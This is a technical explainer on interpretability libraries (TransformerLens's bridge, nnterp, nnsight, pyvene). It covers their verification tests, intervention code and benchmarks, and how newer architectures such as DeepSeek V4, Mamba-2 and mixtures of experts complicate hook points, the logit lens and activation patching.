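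Verification is a separate step. The repository page doesn't list the total number of verified models, but users can get it by calling `get_registry_stats`. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module*, a verification run takes the ten most downloaded unverified models of each architecture by default. With 140 architectures, one full run would test at most 1,400 models, less than a tenth of the list, though later runs can test models further down the list.

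The tests come in numbered phases:

| Phase | What it tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the bridge's results match the original Hugging Face model | 100% |
| 2 | Hooks, caches and gradients on raw weights, compared with HookedTransformer where possible | 75% |
| 3 | The same with processed weights | 75% |
| 4 | Whether generated text is readable, as scored by GPT-2 | 50%, advisory only |
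| 7 and 8 | Image and audio input, for models that accept them | 75% |

Phases 5 and 6 are optional and test the weight-processing steps individually and in combination. A low score in phase 4 does not necessarily mean the adapter is faulty. The translation model M2M100 scored only 38.6% because the test did not specify a target language, but its output was identical to Hugging Face's.

Large models are the hardest to verify because phase 1 holds two copies in memory. For a model with 35 billion parameters in 32-bit precision, the two copies take about 280 gigabytes. The developers often test a tiny model with the same architecture and random weights instead. For example, a tiny version of MiniMax-M2 passed the first three phases with perfect scores, and the developers added the real models, which have over 100 billion parameters, to the list without verifying them.

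A tiny model runs the same code as the full one, so it can expose a wrong connection or a wrong formula, but its settings may differ. One tiny test model happened to use dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero. This revealed that the bridge's wrappers had always been in training mode, so any model with dropout in its settings could give different results each time. The bug didn't show in models without dropout.

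An adapter can also score high when some tests never ran. The adapters for GLM and StarCoder2 both scored 100% in phase 3, which is supposed to cover weight processing. A later review found that compatibility mode crashed on GLM and gave slightly wrong probabilities on StarCoder2, because the library reshaped some of the attention biases with the wrong number of heads. The tests that would have caught this need HookedTransformer as a reference, and the developers had run the verification without it. These tests will probably be skipped for other models too, since most of the newer architectures never had a HookedTransformer version.

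### Adapters written with AI

In April 2026 Larson was planning a tool that would have Claude draft an adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture, and he hoped eventually to automate the work fully. Within months, a single batch of changes added more than 40 adapters, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 credited as co-author.

Some of these adapters were easy to add because they reuse existing ones. Ministral 3 uses Mistral's adapter, and Jais 2 uses Nemotron's. Others required changes to the bridge itself, including the ERNIE, BitNet and dropout fixes. The commit messages give the measurements behind each change, which makes the work easier to check.

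The GLM and StarCoder2 errors came from the same batch. AI has made adapters much easier to write, so verification now limits how many models researchers can rely on, especially when the full-size model needs expensive hardware.

### nnterp and its standard tree

Dumas described nnterp in a paper in November 2025, though the library itself was already in use by then. Like TransformerBridge, it keeps the Hugging Face model, but it does less to it. nnterp passes a dictionary of old and new names to nnsight, which then makes each module available under both. GPT-2's `transformer.h` becomes `layers`, its `attn` becomes `self_attn`, and `transformer.ln_f` becomes `ln_final`. Every model ends up with the same tree:

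```
embed_tokens
layers[i]
    self_attn
    mlp
ln_final
lm_head
```

If nnterp doesn't recognize a model, the user supplies the missing names. Dumas tested 26 Hugging Face model classes, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral.

Because modules with the same name can still return outputs in different formats, nnterp adds accessors. `layers_output[5]` always gives the array of activations leaving layer 5, whether the layer returned it alone or inside a tuple. Users can also assign a new value to it. Similar accessors cover the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLPs.

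Attention patterns are harder to reach in nnterp, as they are in TransformerBridge. nnterp reads them from a variable inside Hugging Face's attention code, so a release that renames the variable can break the access. Four of the 26 classes didn't yet support reading them. Queries, keys, values and MLP neurons had no common names, and Dumas lists them as future work. TransformerBridge reaches more of the model, but nnterp can't introduce an error like the one with ERNIE because it never recomputes attention.

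Whenever nnterp loads a model, it checks output shapes, attention weights and interventions, and tests that skipping layers preserves causality. It can check the attention weights only if the user has enabled access to them.

### What changed in transformers 4.54

The shape test proved useful with version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, when Llama and Qwen layers began to return a plain array instead of a tuple. If a researcher ran two texts of ten tokens each through a model with a stream of 4,096 numbers, `h = layer.output[0]` had previously given the full 2 × 10 × 4,096 array, but now gave only the 10 × 4,096 array for the first text.

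What happens next depends on how the script uses `h`:

| Code | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `h[:, -1, :]` | The last token's stream in both texts | An error |
| `h[:, -1]` | The same | The last entry of the stream at each token of the first text |
| `h.mean(dim=1)` | The average over tokens, for each text | The average over the stream's entries, for each token of the first text |
| `h += v` | Adds the vector v to both texts | Adds v to the first text only |

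The first two lines of code were equivalent before the change, but now only one of them stops the program. The last line is the most misleading because, in a batch of 32 texts, it would apply the intervention to just one, shrinking the average effect to about a thirty-second of its true value. A researcher could easily conclude that the direction v hardly matters in Llama. The line would still work correctly on a single text, so a quick trial might not reveal the problem.

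Dumas reports that nnterp's tests caught the change on the first day. TransformerBridge also had a problem with tuples when Hugging Face changed the layers of Switch Transformers to take and return plain arrays. The bridge's existing wrapper passed a tuple to the second layer, so the developers had to use a different wrapper.

Shape tests can't detect a wrong module whose output has the right shape. In Gemma 2, the attention output has the same shape before and after its extra normalization. A library could attach the name "attention output" to either, and all four of nnterp's tests would pass. Comparing the final logits with Hugging Face's wouldn't help, because a wrong label doesn't change what the model computes. Dumas therefore calls the tests sanity checks and warns that they may miss misidentified modules.

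## Describing interventions as code: nnsight

nnterp's shared names are a thin layer over nnsight, which does the actual reading and changing of activations. Instead of attaching a separate hook function at each point, the researcher writes the whole analysis as one block of Python, called a trace. Inside the block, `model.transformer.h[6].output` stands for a value that the model hasn't computed yet. The NDIF team, which develops the library, published version 0.8.4 on 23 November 2026, and this was still the current version in early December.

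### One trace from start to finish

This trace applies the logit lens to the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small (Python counts from zero). It is adapted from the examples in NDIF's *nnsight*:

```python
import nnsight

text  = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
model = nnsight.TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(text):
    h_l  = model.transformer.h[6].output
    lens = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(h_l))
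    word = lens[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(word))
```

When nnsight loads GPT-2, it builds a tree of wrappers, called Envoys, with the same structure and names as the model's modules. Each wrapper has an `.input` and an `.output`. The documentation NDIF published with version 0.6.2 explains what happens next.

When Python reaches the `with` line, nnsight copies the block's source code and skips the original. It then runs the copy in a separate thread, a second line of execution within the same program, and starts running GPT-2 on the text.

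The user's code pauses at `h[6].output` because the value doesn't exist yet. After GPT-2 computes its first seven layers, a PyTorch hook on the seventh passes that layer's output to the user's code. The output is a 1 × 10 × 768 array, for one text of ten tokens with 768 numbers per token. The model pauses while the user's code continues. Because the code has a real array, it can apply any PyTorch operation to it. Here it applies the final normalization and the unembedding, then picks the top token at the last position.

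GPT-2 will run the same two modules itself later. nnsight keeps the two uses separate, because calling a module directly inside a trace bypasses the hooks.

Once the user's code finishes or requests another value, the model resumes and computes its last five layers. Calling `tracer.stop()` would end the run early. `word` keeps its value after the block because `.save()` marked it, while nnsight discards unsaved arrays. Changing `h[6]` to `h[-1]`, the last layer, makes the program print the model's actual prediction, " Paris".

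The user intervenes by assigning a new value. For example, `model.transformer.h[6].output[:] = 0` fills the array with zeros before the model resumes, so the next layer receives only zeros. In a more selective example from *NNsight and NDIF*, setting three MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10 makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

Changing an array in place can spoil a before-and-after comparison. If a researcher saves a layer's output and then sets it to zero in place, the saved value also becomes zero, because both names refer to the same array. The comparison would then show no difference, even though the intervention changed the output. Calling `.clone()` before saving avoids this.

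### From recorded graphs to running code

In the version described in the paper, Python ran the block straight away, but on placeholders called proxies instead of arrays. Each operation on a proxy added a node to a graph and returned another proxy, so nnsight had to wrap all 217 of PyTorch's basic array operations. The model ran only after the block ended, with the recorded operations inserted at the right places.

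*NNsight and NDIF* calls this record an intervention graph. It describes the model's own computation as a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A is the set of operations and E is the set of connections between them. An intervention adds its own values V′ and operations A′, and connects them to the model in two ways:

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model into one of the user's operations, and a setter carries a result back. The logit lens has one getter, from the layer's output to the normalization, and no setter, because it changes nothing in the model.

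Activation patching needs both a getter and a setter. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B processes two prompts, "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". A getter takes the sixth layer's output at the last token of "Colosseum", and a setter puts it in place of the output at the last token of "Louvre". The prediction for the Louvre then changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

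The combined graph can't contain a loop. For instance, a researcher can't use layer 8's output to change layer 3's input in the same run, because layer 8's output depends on layer 3's input.

The main advantage of a graph is that it is data, so a program can store it, check it, or send it to another machine that holds the model. The drawback is that a proxy has no value while the user's code runs, so Python cannot evaluate an ordinary condition such as `if h.mean() > 0`.

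Version 0.5, which was out by September 2025, replaced the graph with the threads described above. For users, the main differences are these:

| Task | Recorded graph | Running code |
|---|---|---|
| Print a value | nnsight's own `log` | Python's `print` |
| Loop over data | `session.iter` or nnsight's own `list` | An ordinary `for` loop |
| Act on a condition | Not with an ordinary `if` | An ordinary `if` |
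| Read layer 5, then layer 2 | Works | An error |

The restriction in the last row comes from the new design. By the time the code has received layer 5's output, the model has already passed layer 2, and nnsight can't go back for it. In version 0.6.2, trying to read layer 2 at that point raises an `OutOfOrderError`, which stops the program instead of returning a wrong value. A script that loops over the layers from last to first therefore has to be changed to loop from first to last. The restriction still applies when models share names, and nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices* tells users to read `layers_output[1]` before `layers_output[2]`.

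### Gradients, batches and generated text

The gradient of an output with respect to an activation measures how much the output would change if each number in the activation rose slightly. Researchers use it to estimate the effect of many interventions without running each one. PyTorch computes gradients backwards, from the output to the first layer, and nnsight opens a second trace for this:

```python
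with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    h_l = model.transformer.h[6].output
    with model.output.logits.sum().backward():
        grad = h_l.grad.save()
```

The code can access only gradients inside the inner block, so it has to collect any activations first. The order rule applies in reverse, so layer 10's gradient comes before layer 5's. A real analysis would usually replace the sum of all the logits with something more specific, such as the difference between two words' logits.

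To process several prompts in one run, the user gives each its own `invoke` block, which has access only to that prompt's part of each array. Activation patching then fits in a single trace. This version is adapted from NNsight's guide for AI agents:

```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)
    with tracer.invoke("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
        clean = model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1]
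        barrier()
    with tracer.invoke("The Colosseum is in"):
        barrier()
        model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1] = clean
        logits = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

Both blocks use the same layer, so the first has to read the activation before the second can write it. The barrier holds each block until the other has reached the same point. According to the guide, Python would otherwise report that `clean` is undefined.

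An `invoke` block without a prompt covers the whole batch. It also has its own thread, so one block can read layer 5 and the next can read layer 2 despite the order rule. A comment in the guide describes the second block as a new forward pass, but according to the rest of the documentation, all the blocks share one.

Language models generate text one token at a time, with a forward pass for each. In a `model.generate` block, `tracer.iter` loops over these passes, so the logit lens can follow a whole answer:

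```python
with model.generate("Hello", max_new_tokens=5) as tracer:
    words = nnsight.save([])
    for step in tracer.iter[:5]:
        h_l  = model.transformer.h[6].output
        lens = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(h_l))
        words.append(lens[0, -1].argmax(-1))
```

An `if step == 2` inside the loop would restrict an intervention to the third new token. Without the 5 in `tracer.iter[:5]`, the loop waits for a sixth pass that never happens, and nnsight skips any code after the loop with only a warning.

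### Reaching inside a module

Source tracing gives nnsight access to values computed inside a module, such as attention patterns. It modifies the module's forward function at runtime so that a trace can read or replace the input and output of any operation in that function.

Printing `model.transformer.h[0].attn.source` lists the operations next to the lines of code they come from. For GPT-2's attention they include `attention_interface_0`, which computes the attention itself, and `self_c_proj_0`, which multiplies the result by the output matrix. This trace saves the first layer's attention pattern:

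```python
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    result  = model.transformer.h[0].attn.source.attention_interface_0.output
    pattern = result[1].save()
```

The `[1]` is necessary because the operation returns two items, the heads' outputs and then the attention weights. The recipe for extracting attention patterns in NNsight's guide mistakenly takes the first item, although the guide's own printout of the code shows the weights second. The mistake would be visible in the shapes, since for this ten-token prompt the pattern is 1 × 12 × 10 × 10 and the heads' outputs are 1 × 10 × 12 × 64. As with TransformerBridge, the model has to run in eager mode.

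Source tracing can reach more of a model than any fixed set of hook points, without an adapter. But it uses names from Hugging Face's code, so if a new release renames `attention_interface`, the trace stops with an error. The number at the end of `attention_interface_0` distinguishes repeated calls to the same function. If a release inserted another call before the existing one, `attention_interface_0` would refer to the new call, and the trace might keep running with a different value.

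### What carries over to another model

nnsight can trace any PyTorch module, including networks that aren't transformers or language models. One of NDIF's examples wraps a network of just two linear layers. The methods for reading, replacing, batching and taking gradients are the same for all of them, so a researcher who moves from GPT-2 to a new architecture has no new tool to learn and doesn't have to wait for a maintainer to add support.

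Module paths differ between model families, so the logit lens trace above needs Llama's module names to run on Llama. nnsight can give modules extra names, as it does for nnterp, but someone has to supply the list of names.

For example, circuit-tracer, which works out which features inside a model led to its output, ran only on TransformerLens until January 2026, when its developers added nnsight as an alternative. It can now open models that TransformerLens doesn't support, but for each new architecture someone has to fill in a table that matches the names circuit-tracer uses to the model's own modules. A TransformerBridge adapter does this work once for everyone, whereas with nnsight alone each tool's developers have to do it themselves.

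An update can also break a trace on the model it was written for. In the documentation for version 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returns a tuple, and the logit lens example takes its first item with `.output[0]`. By version 0.8.4, the layer returns a plain array, probably because Hugging Face changed its GPT-2 code as it had changed Llama's. The old example would still run, but `.output[0]` would select the first text, and the example would print only a prediction for the word after "The" instead of ten predictions, one for each token.

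nnsight's own syntax has changed too. According to NNsight's *Changelog* (2024), version 0.3 changed `.input` from all of a module's inputs to just the first one. Under the old meaning, `.input[0][0]` was the full array of activations, but now it is the vector for the first token of the first text. *NNsight and NDIF* contains code in both styles. One of its examples trains a small addition to an MLP and uses the old form. Under the current meaning, the code would compute the addition from the first token alone and add the same vector at every position, and PyTorch would accept this because the shapes are compatible.

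A published trace therefore needs the version numbers of both nnsight and the transformers library. Before running an old trace, a researcher can use `model.scan`, which works out the shapes of activations without running the full model. This would catch both errors above if the researcher knows what shapes to expect.

### Configurations instead of code: pyvene

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) also works with PyTorch models, but its users describe an intervention in a configuration instead of programming it. To remove the first layer's MLP output, for example, the user specifies the layer, the component and the replacement value, and pyvene attaches the hooks.

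Interventions in pyvene can be fixed or have trainable parts. A trainable intervention can search for the direction in an activation that carries a certain piece of information, so the researcher doesn't need to know the direction in advance, as they would with a fixed one. Wu and colleagues demonstrate the library by testing whether a model's internal steps match a simpler causal explanation and by locating where the model stores knowledge.

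A configuration is easier to share than a trace because another researcher can see what it changes without following a program, and pyvene also supports sharing the modified model. Code is more flexible, since a few lines of nnsight can read a value, test it and then decide which layer to change, while a configuration can express only what its format allows. The intervention graph was a compromise, since users wrote code and nnsight stored it as data. *NNsight and NDIF* notes that pyvene can run on top of nnsight, so the two approaches can also be combined.

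### Speed compared with other libraries

*NNsight and NDIF* also compares the speed of nnsight with that of pyvene, TransformerLens and baukit, a small collection of tools for tracing and editing activations. The team ran all four on one machine with four Nvidia H100 processors. They measured how long each library took to load a model and then to carry out activation patching on 32 sentences from a standard dataset, in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The average times in seconds were:

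| Library | Load GPT-2 XL | Load Gemma 7B | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT-2 XL | Patch Gemma 7B | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.15 | 6.11 | 4.53 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.14 | 6.26 | 5.74 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 8.99 | 21.56 | 20.63 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.53 | 6.35 | 5.99 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as the others to load a model, which the paper attributes to converting the weights. Patching times were comparable on Gemma and Llama, where TransformerLens was slightly faster than the others, but on GPT-2 XL it took almost three times as long. The paper describes the patching times as comparable for all three models and doesn't explain the difference on GPT-2 XL.

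These measurements are of older versions, from when TransformerLens still rewrote every model and nnsight still recorded graphs. They also cover only one fairly simple intervention, so they are of little use for judging analyses that make thousands. When circuit-tracer added nnsight in January 2026, its developers found it somewhat slower than TransformerLens for interventions. nnsight's release notes for December 2025 describe speed improvements that matter most when an analysis makes many interventions, and an option to reuse the captured code when the same trace runs repeatedly. circuit-tracer's developers moved to nnsight 0.6.1 in February 2026 and expected it to be faster, but they gave no new timings.

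## Assumptions about architecture built into the shared names

Offering the same hook points on every model assumes that all models have the matching parts. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_mid` is the residual stream between the attention and the MLP of the sixth layer. GPT-2 and Llama have such a point because they run attention first and the MLP second. Some other models run the two in parallel, so they never compute this value and an adapter cannot supply it.

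The lists of hook points keep growing. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, presents interp-engine, an open-source library with 34 standard hook points for models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Each new name gives access to more of the model, but it also adds an assumption about how models work. These are the assumptions that cause the most trouble, apart from the one about LayerNorm that rules out centring in RMSNorm models:

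| Assumption | A design that breaks it | What the tools do | What the analysis loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention runs before the MLP | Parallel blocks, as in Cohere's models | Hook only the parts that exist | The stream between attention and MLP |
| One normalization comes before each part | Gemma 2 adds one after each part, and OLMo 2 has only those after | Reuse the names `ln1` and `ln2` | A fixed meaning for those names, and each head's separate effect |
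| Each head has its own keys and values | Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads | Give keys and values their own head count | Changes to one head's keys alone |
| Keys and values come straight from each token's stream | DeepSeek V3 compresses them, and DeepSeek V4 also merges tokens | Wrap the model's own attention code | Interventions on a single head or token |
| The model stores its attention patterns | Fused attention kernels | Switch to slower attention code | Speed and long prompts |
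| Every neuron runs on every token | Mixtures of experts | Wrap all the experts as one MLP | Neuron-by-neuron comparisons |
| Every layer has softmax attention | Mamba-2, and hybrids such as Qwen3.5 | Make attention optional, and compute a substitute for Mamba-2 | Attention weights that sum to one |
| There is one residual stream | DeepSeek V4, with four | Add hook points for several streams, in interp-engine | A single input for lenses, probes and SAEs |

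### The order of attention, MLP and normalization

In a standard layer with input h, the attention writes to the stream first and the MLP reads the result:

m = h + Attn(norm₁(h))

h′ = m + MLP(norm₂(m))

Here m is `hook_resid_mid`. A parallel layer computes both parts from the same input and adds them together:

h′ = h + Attn(norm(h)) + MLP(norm(h))

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* describes this design for Cohere's models and for CodeGen. `hook_resid_mid` is usually an alias for the input to `ln2`, but Cohere's models have only one normalization per layer, so the alias has no target. A researcher could add the attention output to h by hand and get an array of the right shape, but no part of the model takes that sum as input.

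An experiment on a Llama model might find that an MLP responds to the output of an attention head in the same layer. The same experiment on a Cohere model would find no effect, because the MLP can't receive that head's output. The Cohere model may still do the same computation over two layers.

Cohere's models multiply the logits by 1/16 after the unembedding, which also affects the logit lens. The adapter folds this factor into the unembedding matrix when it processes the weights. On raw weights, a lens that stops at the unembedding ranks the tokens correctly but exaggerates the model's confidence. For example, if the true gap between two logits is 1, one token is 2.7 times as likely as the other, but without the factor the gap is 16 and the token looks about 9 million times as likely.

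The placement of normalization also varies. Llama normalizes the residual stream before each attention layer and each MLP. Gemma 2 also normalizes the output of each, while OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the outputs. The bridge still calls OLMo 2's two normalizations `ln1` and `ln2`, although TransformerLens elsewhere defines `ln1` as the normalization before attention. As a result, `blocks.5.ln1.hook_in` is the residual stream in Llama but the attention output in OLMo 2. In OLMo 2, the usual alias for `hook_resid_mid` would return the MLP's output unless the adapter redirects it, so users should check the alias before running an old script.

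When a model normalizes the attention output, it divides every head's contribution by a number that depends on all the heads, which makes it harder to isolate what one head contributes. Suppose two heads write (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their sum, (2, 2), has a root mean square of 2, so after RMSNorm the first head contributes (1, 0), ignoring the learned scale. If a researcher sets the second head to zero, the sum becomes (2, 0), with a root mean square of 1.41, and the first head now contributes (1.41, 0). Removing the second head has therefore also strengthened the first by 41%. Llama doesn't normalize the attention output, so the first head would add (2, 0) to the residual stream in both cases.

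OLMo 2 and Qwen3 also normalize each query and key before comparing them. `attn.q.hook_out` gives the query before normalization, which isn't the one the model uses to compute attention scores. For StableLM models that also do this, the bridge adds separate hook points after the normalization.

### Shared and compressed keys

In GPT-2, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each key-value head, so setting the keys of one key-value head to zero changes four attention patterns. A researcher who patches the keys one head at a time gets 12 results per layer in GPT-2 Small and 8 in Llama, and each Llama result combines the effects on four heads. To change only one of those four heads, the researcher can edit its query, attention pattern or output.

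GPTBigCode shares one key-value head among all its query heads. Some versions of Gemma 4, which Raschka covers in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, reuse keys and values across layers, so one change to them can affect several layers. Apple's OpenELM has a different number of heads in each layer, and the bridge offers no separate hooks for its queries, keys and values.

DeepSeek V3 uses latent attention. For each token, it computes a short vector c, the latent, and derives the keys and values of every head i from it:

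c = norm(W_down · x)

k_i = W_K,i · c  and  v_i = W_V,i · c

Each key also includes a small positional part that all heads share. The latent vector c has 512 entries and each layer has 128 heads, so storing c takes much less memory than storing every head's keys and values. Changing c changes the keys and values of all 128 heads at once. To change only one head's key, a researcher needs code that computes that key, k_i, separately, and fast implementations often skip this step by merging the key matrix W_K,i into the query. The vector c is therefore the easiest place to intervene, but it has no counterpart in GPT-2 or Llama.

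*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two larger changes to attention in V4-Pro and V4-Flash. Both models also compress keys and values across tokens. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, most layers alternate between 4-fold and 128-fold compression, and both types of layer also keep uncompressed entries for recent tokens.

A column of the attention pattern can therefore represent a whole block of text. If a head attends strongly to a block of 128 tokens, the researcher knows only roughly where the information came from. Nanda's induction test, which repeats 50 random tokens, doesn't fill one such block, so in the 128-fold layers it could measure only attention to recent tokens.

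All the query heads in V4 share a single key-value head, as NVIDIA documents. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) adds that each compressed entry serves as both key and value, so editing an entry changes both where the heads attend and what they copy. The softmax also includes an extra column that doesn't correspond to any token. If a tool drops this column, the remaining weights sum to less than one, and nnterp's check on attention weights would reject a model that works correctly.

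Even ordinary attention patterns take a lot of memory to read. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention never store them, so TransformerBridge, nnsight and nnterp use the eager implementation, which stores a pattern that grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 100,000 tokens, one head's pattern has 10 billion entries and takes 20 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. Researchers therefore study attention patterns mostly on short prompts, while DeepSeek designed V4 for up to a million tokens.

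### Neurons and experts

In a dense model such as GPT-2, every MLP neuron has a value at every token, so a researcher can list the texts that activate a given neuron most. Qwen3 30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and runs only 8 of them for each token. A neuron in one of these experts has no value for most tokens. Filling the gaps with zeros would make a neuron that was computed but inactive look the same as one that was never computed.

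The bridge wraps the whole mixture of experts as a single `mlp`, so `mlp.hook_out` still gives the experts' combined output, and direct logit attribution still works for the mixture as a whole. Studying one expert is harder because Hugging Face stores all the experts' weights in shared arrays, so individual experts have no modules of their own to hook. The adapter for Qwen3's mixtures also can't wrap versions that include some dense layers.

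Like a rounding difference, an intervention can change which experts run. Gradients can't predict such a switch because they measure only what happens when the same experts keep running.

DeepSeek V4 has the opposite problem in its first few layers, where a fixed table assigns experts by token ID. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model*, the residual stream still affects how much weight each chosen expert gets, but not which experts run. If a researcher patches the stream for "Paris" into the position of "Rome" before one of these layers, the experts for "Rome" will process it. This combination never occurs in normal use, so a surprising result might come from the mismatch rather than the information in the stream.

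### Effective attention in Mamba-2

Mamba-2 is a state-space model, which replaces attention with a running summary. Each head keeps a state S of fixed size and updates it at every token i:

S_i = a_i · S_{i−1} + d_i · B_i · x_iᵀ

y_i = S_iᵀ · C_i + D · x_i

The vector x_i is the content to store, B_i determines where in the state it goes, and C_i determines what the head reads back. The step size d_i controls how strongly the head writes, and the decay a_i, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old state remains. The learned constant D passes some of the current content directly to the output.

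Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly removes the state:

y_i = Σ_{j≤i} M_ij · d_j · x_j + D · x_i

M_ij = (a_{j+1} · … · a_i) · (C_i · B_j)

M is the effective attention matrix. C_i acts as a query, B_j as a key and x_j as a value, while the decays reduce the influence of older tokens. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, used this view to apply explanation methods built for transformers to Mamba. The view doesn't extend to every recurrent model. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* points out that LSTMs, an older kind of network with non-linear updates, have no such matrix.

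The bridge computes M from the cache after a run. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.ssm2_mixer module* documents the calculation, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.mamba2 module* has a function that applies it to one layer or all of them:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
M = compute_effective_attention(model, cache, layer=5,
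                                include_dt_scaling=True)
```

The last option multiplies each column by its step size d_j, which gives the exact weights in the sum above. It is off by default, so a token that the head barely wrote to its state can still look important. The result has the same shape as an attention pattern, with one matrix per head. The documentation recommends prompts of at most about 2,000 tokens. For a layer with 80 heads, the matrices for a 2,048-token prompt take 1.3 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

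M has the same shape as an attention pattern, so scripts written for attention patterns will run on it, but its entries mean something different. For example, a head might have a single-entry state, a decay of 0.5 and a step size of 1. If B is −0.2, 2 and 1 at three tokens and C is 2 at the third, the third row of M is (−0.1, 2, 2). One weight is negative and the row sums to 3.9, neither of which can happen with softmax. An induction test can still rank the heads within a Mamba-2 model, but the scores aren't comparable with those from GPT-2.

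Claims about individual heads need more care, for three reasons:

- Before Mamba-2 computes B, C and x, a convolution mixes each token with a few earlier ones. Column j therefore includes information from the tokens just before j. A head could pass on the previous token through its diagonal weight, and M would not show this.
- Heads in the same group share B and C. In a layer with one group, C_i · B_j is identical for every head, and the heads differ only in their decays and step sizes. If M suggests that a head searches for names, the same is true of the whole group.
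- The model never computes M, so there is no hook point for changing it. A researcher can change B at one token, but this affects the whole column for every head in the group.

M can therefore be evidence that a head carried information from around one position to another, but not that the head searches for a particular kind of token. The function also does not accept the first version of Mamba, in which each channel has its own decays and therefore its own matrix, making thousands of matrices per layer.

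The bridge's standard verification doesn't cover Mamba models because they lack the "transformer-shaped" hooks and weights that the tests assume, according to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026). The developers check these models with separate integration tests.

Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 have full softmax attention in only some layers. The bridge makes attention optional for these models, so `hook_pattern` may exist in one layer and be missing from the next. An average over all attention heads then covers only some of the layers, and a fair comparison with Llama would have to report which ones. The query weights differ too. Half of Qwen3.5's query matrix computes a gate, and the bridge removes that half when it processes the weights.

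### Four residual streams

DeepSeek V4 also replaces the single residual stream with four, using a method called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. Each token starts with four copies of its embedding. Every attention or mixture-of-experts part F then updates the streams as follows:

X′ = P · X + w · F(r · X)

X is an array with one stream per row, each 4,096 numbers wide in V4-Flash. The four read weights r merge the streams into one vector for F, and the four write weights w distribute F's output across the streams. P is a 4 × 4 matrix that mixes the streams. Its entries are never negative and each row and column sums to 1, which prevents repeated mixing from amplifying the signal. The model computes r, w and P separately for each token.

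Direct logit attribution needs only a small change. If f stands for the weights that merge the four streams after the last layer L, then part l contributes its output multiplied by

g_l = f · P_L · … · P_{l+1} · w_l

All these weights act across streams and apply equally to every entry of a vector, so g_l is a single number for each part and token. The researcher records the weights during the run and treats them as constants, as with LayerNorm's divisor.

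Activation patching also carries over if the researcher copies all four streams at a token. Patching one stream is a new kind of experiment, and the results so far vary between models. For *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters because no such model was publicly available. They set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions was undone by restoring the stream. They also froze the mixing weights at their original values because removing streams would otherwise have changed them.

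When streams 0 and 2 were both missing, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage and restoring stream 2 undid 75%. The gap was wider for streams 1 and 3, where the figures were 67% and 82%, even though the streams held fairly similar representations. Similarity alone therefore doesn't show that two streams are interchangeable.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied V4-Flash. They used 1 / Σ p_s², where p_s is stream s's share of the read weight, to measure how many streams each part effectively reads. The result is 1 if one stream has all the weight and 4 if all have equal shares. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. The dominant stream changes with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominate the reading at 32 of 44 sites in the first 22 layers, and streams 2 and 3 at 36 of 42 sites after that. Earlier work on models with 120 and 360 million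 parameters had found one dominant stream throughout, so a researcher might have expected to study only that stream in larger models.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the mixing matters by replacing P with the identity matrix, which keeps the streams separate. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.9% when done in the last 21 layers, but by 41% in the first 22. Researchers can therefore follow a single stream fairly safely through the second half of the model, but in the first half its contents may come from other streams.

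### The logit lens with four streams

The logit lens needs one vector, and V4 has four at every layer. The analyst now has to choose weights c_s for combining them:

logits = W_U · norm(Σ_s c_s · x_s)

A script that passes in all four streams at once may still run, because PyTorch accepts the extra dimension and returns four predictions. These predictions can differ. Suppose there are two streams, (4, 0) and (0, 3), whose entries are the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". RMSNorm doesn't change which score is higher, so the first stream predicts "Paris" and the second predicts "Rome".

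| Weights | What the lens measures | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's final merging step | What the model would predict if it stopped here | 0.2 and 0.8 give (0.8, 2.4) | Rome |
| The next part's read weights | What the next part receives | 0.9 and 0.1 give (3.6, 0.3) | Paris |
| Equal weights | The average of the streams | 0.5 and 0.5 give (2, 1.5) | Paris |
| One stream at a time | What each stream contains | (4, 0) and (0, 3) | Paris, then Rome |

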